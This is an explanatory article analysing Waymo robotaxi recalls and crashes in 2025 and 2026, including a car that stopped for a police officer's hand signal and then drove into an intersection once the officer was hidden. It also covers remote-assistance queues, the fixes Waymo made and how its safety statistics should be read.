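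Suppose ten remote assistants each need 20 seconds per question, so together they answer 30 a minute. If 60 questions a minute arrive, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes it holds 300 questions, and a car that asks now must wait another ten minutes. Remote assistance works well for surprises that affect one car at a time, but badly for a change that affects every car at once, such as a new traffic law that takes effect overnight before engineers have put it into the cars.

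### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises Waymo's filing, recall 26E087:

1. A Waymo approached an intersection where police were directing traffic, and an officer signalled it to stop.
2. It stopped at the line.
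3. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its view.
4. The intersection appeared clear, so the Waymo drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo sent to the government in May and that very probably describes the same collision. The collision happened in Austin at 8 mph. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The Waymo slowed to let it pass, but the cars touched, and tow trucks removed both. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo's report mentions the officers but not the signal to the Waymo or the blocked view, so someone who read only that report might conclude that the car had never noticed the officer's signal.

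The car detected the officer's signal, because it stopped, but it didn't keep acting on the signal once the officer was out of sight. As with the pedestrian who walks behind a van, something inside the car has to keep a record, in this case of whether an officer told it to stop. The problem is representation-hungry on both counts, since the officer is absent and the instruction is abstract.

When traffic blocked the view, the car's tracking software may have dropped the officer, along with all the information attached to that officer. Or the car may have kept an estimate of where the officer was standing but lost the instruction, because it read the hand signal afresh at each moment, like the colour of a traffic light, and the signal was no longer visible.

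Waymo could use a closed intersection to test whether and how its cars remember an officer's instruction. An officer signals a car to stop, then lowers the hand while staying in full view. If the car drives off, it does not retain the instruction even when it can see the officer. If it waits, but drives off when a van hides the officer, its memory of the instruction depends on tracking the officer. If it waits in both cases, it keeps the instruction separately from its tracking of the officer, like a driver who waits until somebody waves the traffic on.

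Whichever it was, keeping track of the person would not have been enough. A box marked "officer, hidden" on the car's internal map gives the car a reason to avoid hitting the officer, but not to stay behind the line. The retrained PlanT in TrafficSignBench had an entry that kept a sign's rule in force after the sign had disappeared. A Waymo needs an equivalent for spoken or gestured orders, which is harder because an officer's order has no fixed range and lasts until the officer or the situation ends it.

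Ranking the traffic light above the officer might also have contributed. If the light was green, the car may have gone back to obeying it as soon as the officer was hidden, although the officer's order should still have overridden the light.

Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That day, the other Waymo tried to pass the police on Interstate 280.

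In another crash, in January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records one injury. According to Head Topics, the girl was nine and had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic, and the Waymo was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The car probably could not have seen her earlier, and memory would not have helped if its sensors had not yet detected her. NHTSA must judge whether the car should have been driving more slowly, given the school, the hour and the stopped cars. A well-trained habit could slow a car in those conditions, but obeying the officer in Austin required the car to remember the order.

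### What Waymo changed each time

The remedies suggest how much of the adapting the cars do by themselves:

| Failure | Most likely kind | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong ranking, after a wrong prediction | Put staying stopped above not impeding other vehicles |
| Passing a school bus, January 2026 | Failure to recognise, by a remote assistant | NTSB still investigating |
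| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Failure to recognise, wrong ranking, or both | Restricted freeway driving, then added new software, better advance information on closures and more remote assistance |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong ranking of progress and danger | Kept cars away from roads likely to flood |
| Hidden officer, May 2026 | Losing track of an instruction | New software |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Probably failure to recognise | Stopped driving on freeways |

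Waymo often responded first by restricting where its cars could go. It did so after the flood, after the construction-zone incidents of April and May, and in November. It put the first flood restrictions in place on the day of the incident, without retraining, because weather controls and maps are explicit and engineers can edit them directly. For the same reason, a design like Waymo's could handle the Japanese speed limit fairly easily. Engineers could lower the stored limit on every affected street before 1 September, and the validation layer could check each path against the new limit.

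Most of this flexibility comes from Waymo's staff, who have to learn of the change, work out which roads it affects and send out the update. When a road crew or a police officer changes the rules on the spot, the car has to detect the change and work out where it applies on its own. Most of the failures on freeways and at the hand-directed intersection happened in these situations.

### Two hundred million miles

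Despite these failures, Waymo has a good injury record. The company says its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, over 150 times the distance Tesla has reported without a safety monitor. It also says they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, it reported 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries than human drivers.

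Waymo compiled all of these comparisons itself. They depend on its estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same kinds of road, which could be too high. But the gap is wide. If Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes where its cars had five, and the true number was 50, its cars would still have had 90% fewer.

There is less outside evidence, but it points the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. The number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but its fleet there had also grown. The newspaper did the calculation independently, but the federal data come from reports that the companies, including Waymo, submit themselves.

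A car can break rules and still seldom hurt anyone, because a violation leads to an injury only if somebody is in the way and the car fails to avoid them. Waymo made this point about the school buses, saying that the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally while its cars drove past. To avoid a collision, a car has to represent people and vehicles and predict where they will go, but it doesn't have to know whether it is breaking a rule.

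That protection is limited because other people rely on cars to follow the rules. The driver in Austin entered the intersection because an officer had said it was safe. Road workers turn their backs on traffic because cones separate them from it, and children cross in front of a bus because its arm is out. A violation in these places is much more likely than usual to put the car in somebody's path.

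Such moments are very rare in 200 million miles of driving, so an average over those miles barely reflects how well the cars handle them. A better measure would be the share of closures that the cars handle correctly. Eleven entries into closed lanes in six weeks would be a failure rate of 0.1% if the cars had encountered 11,000 closures in that time, and 10% if they had encountered 110.
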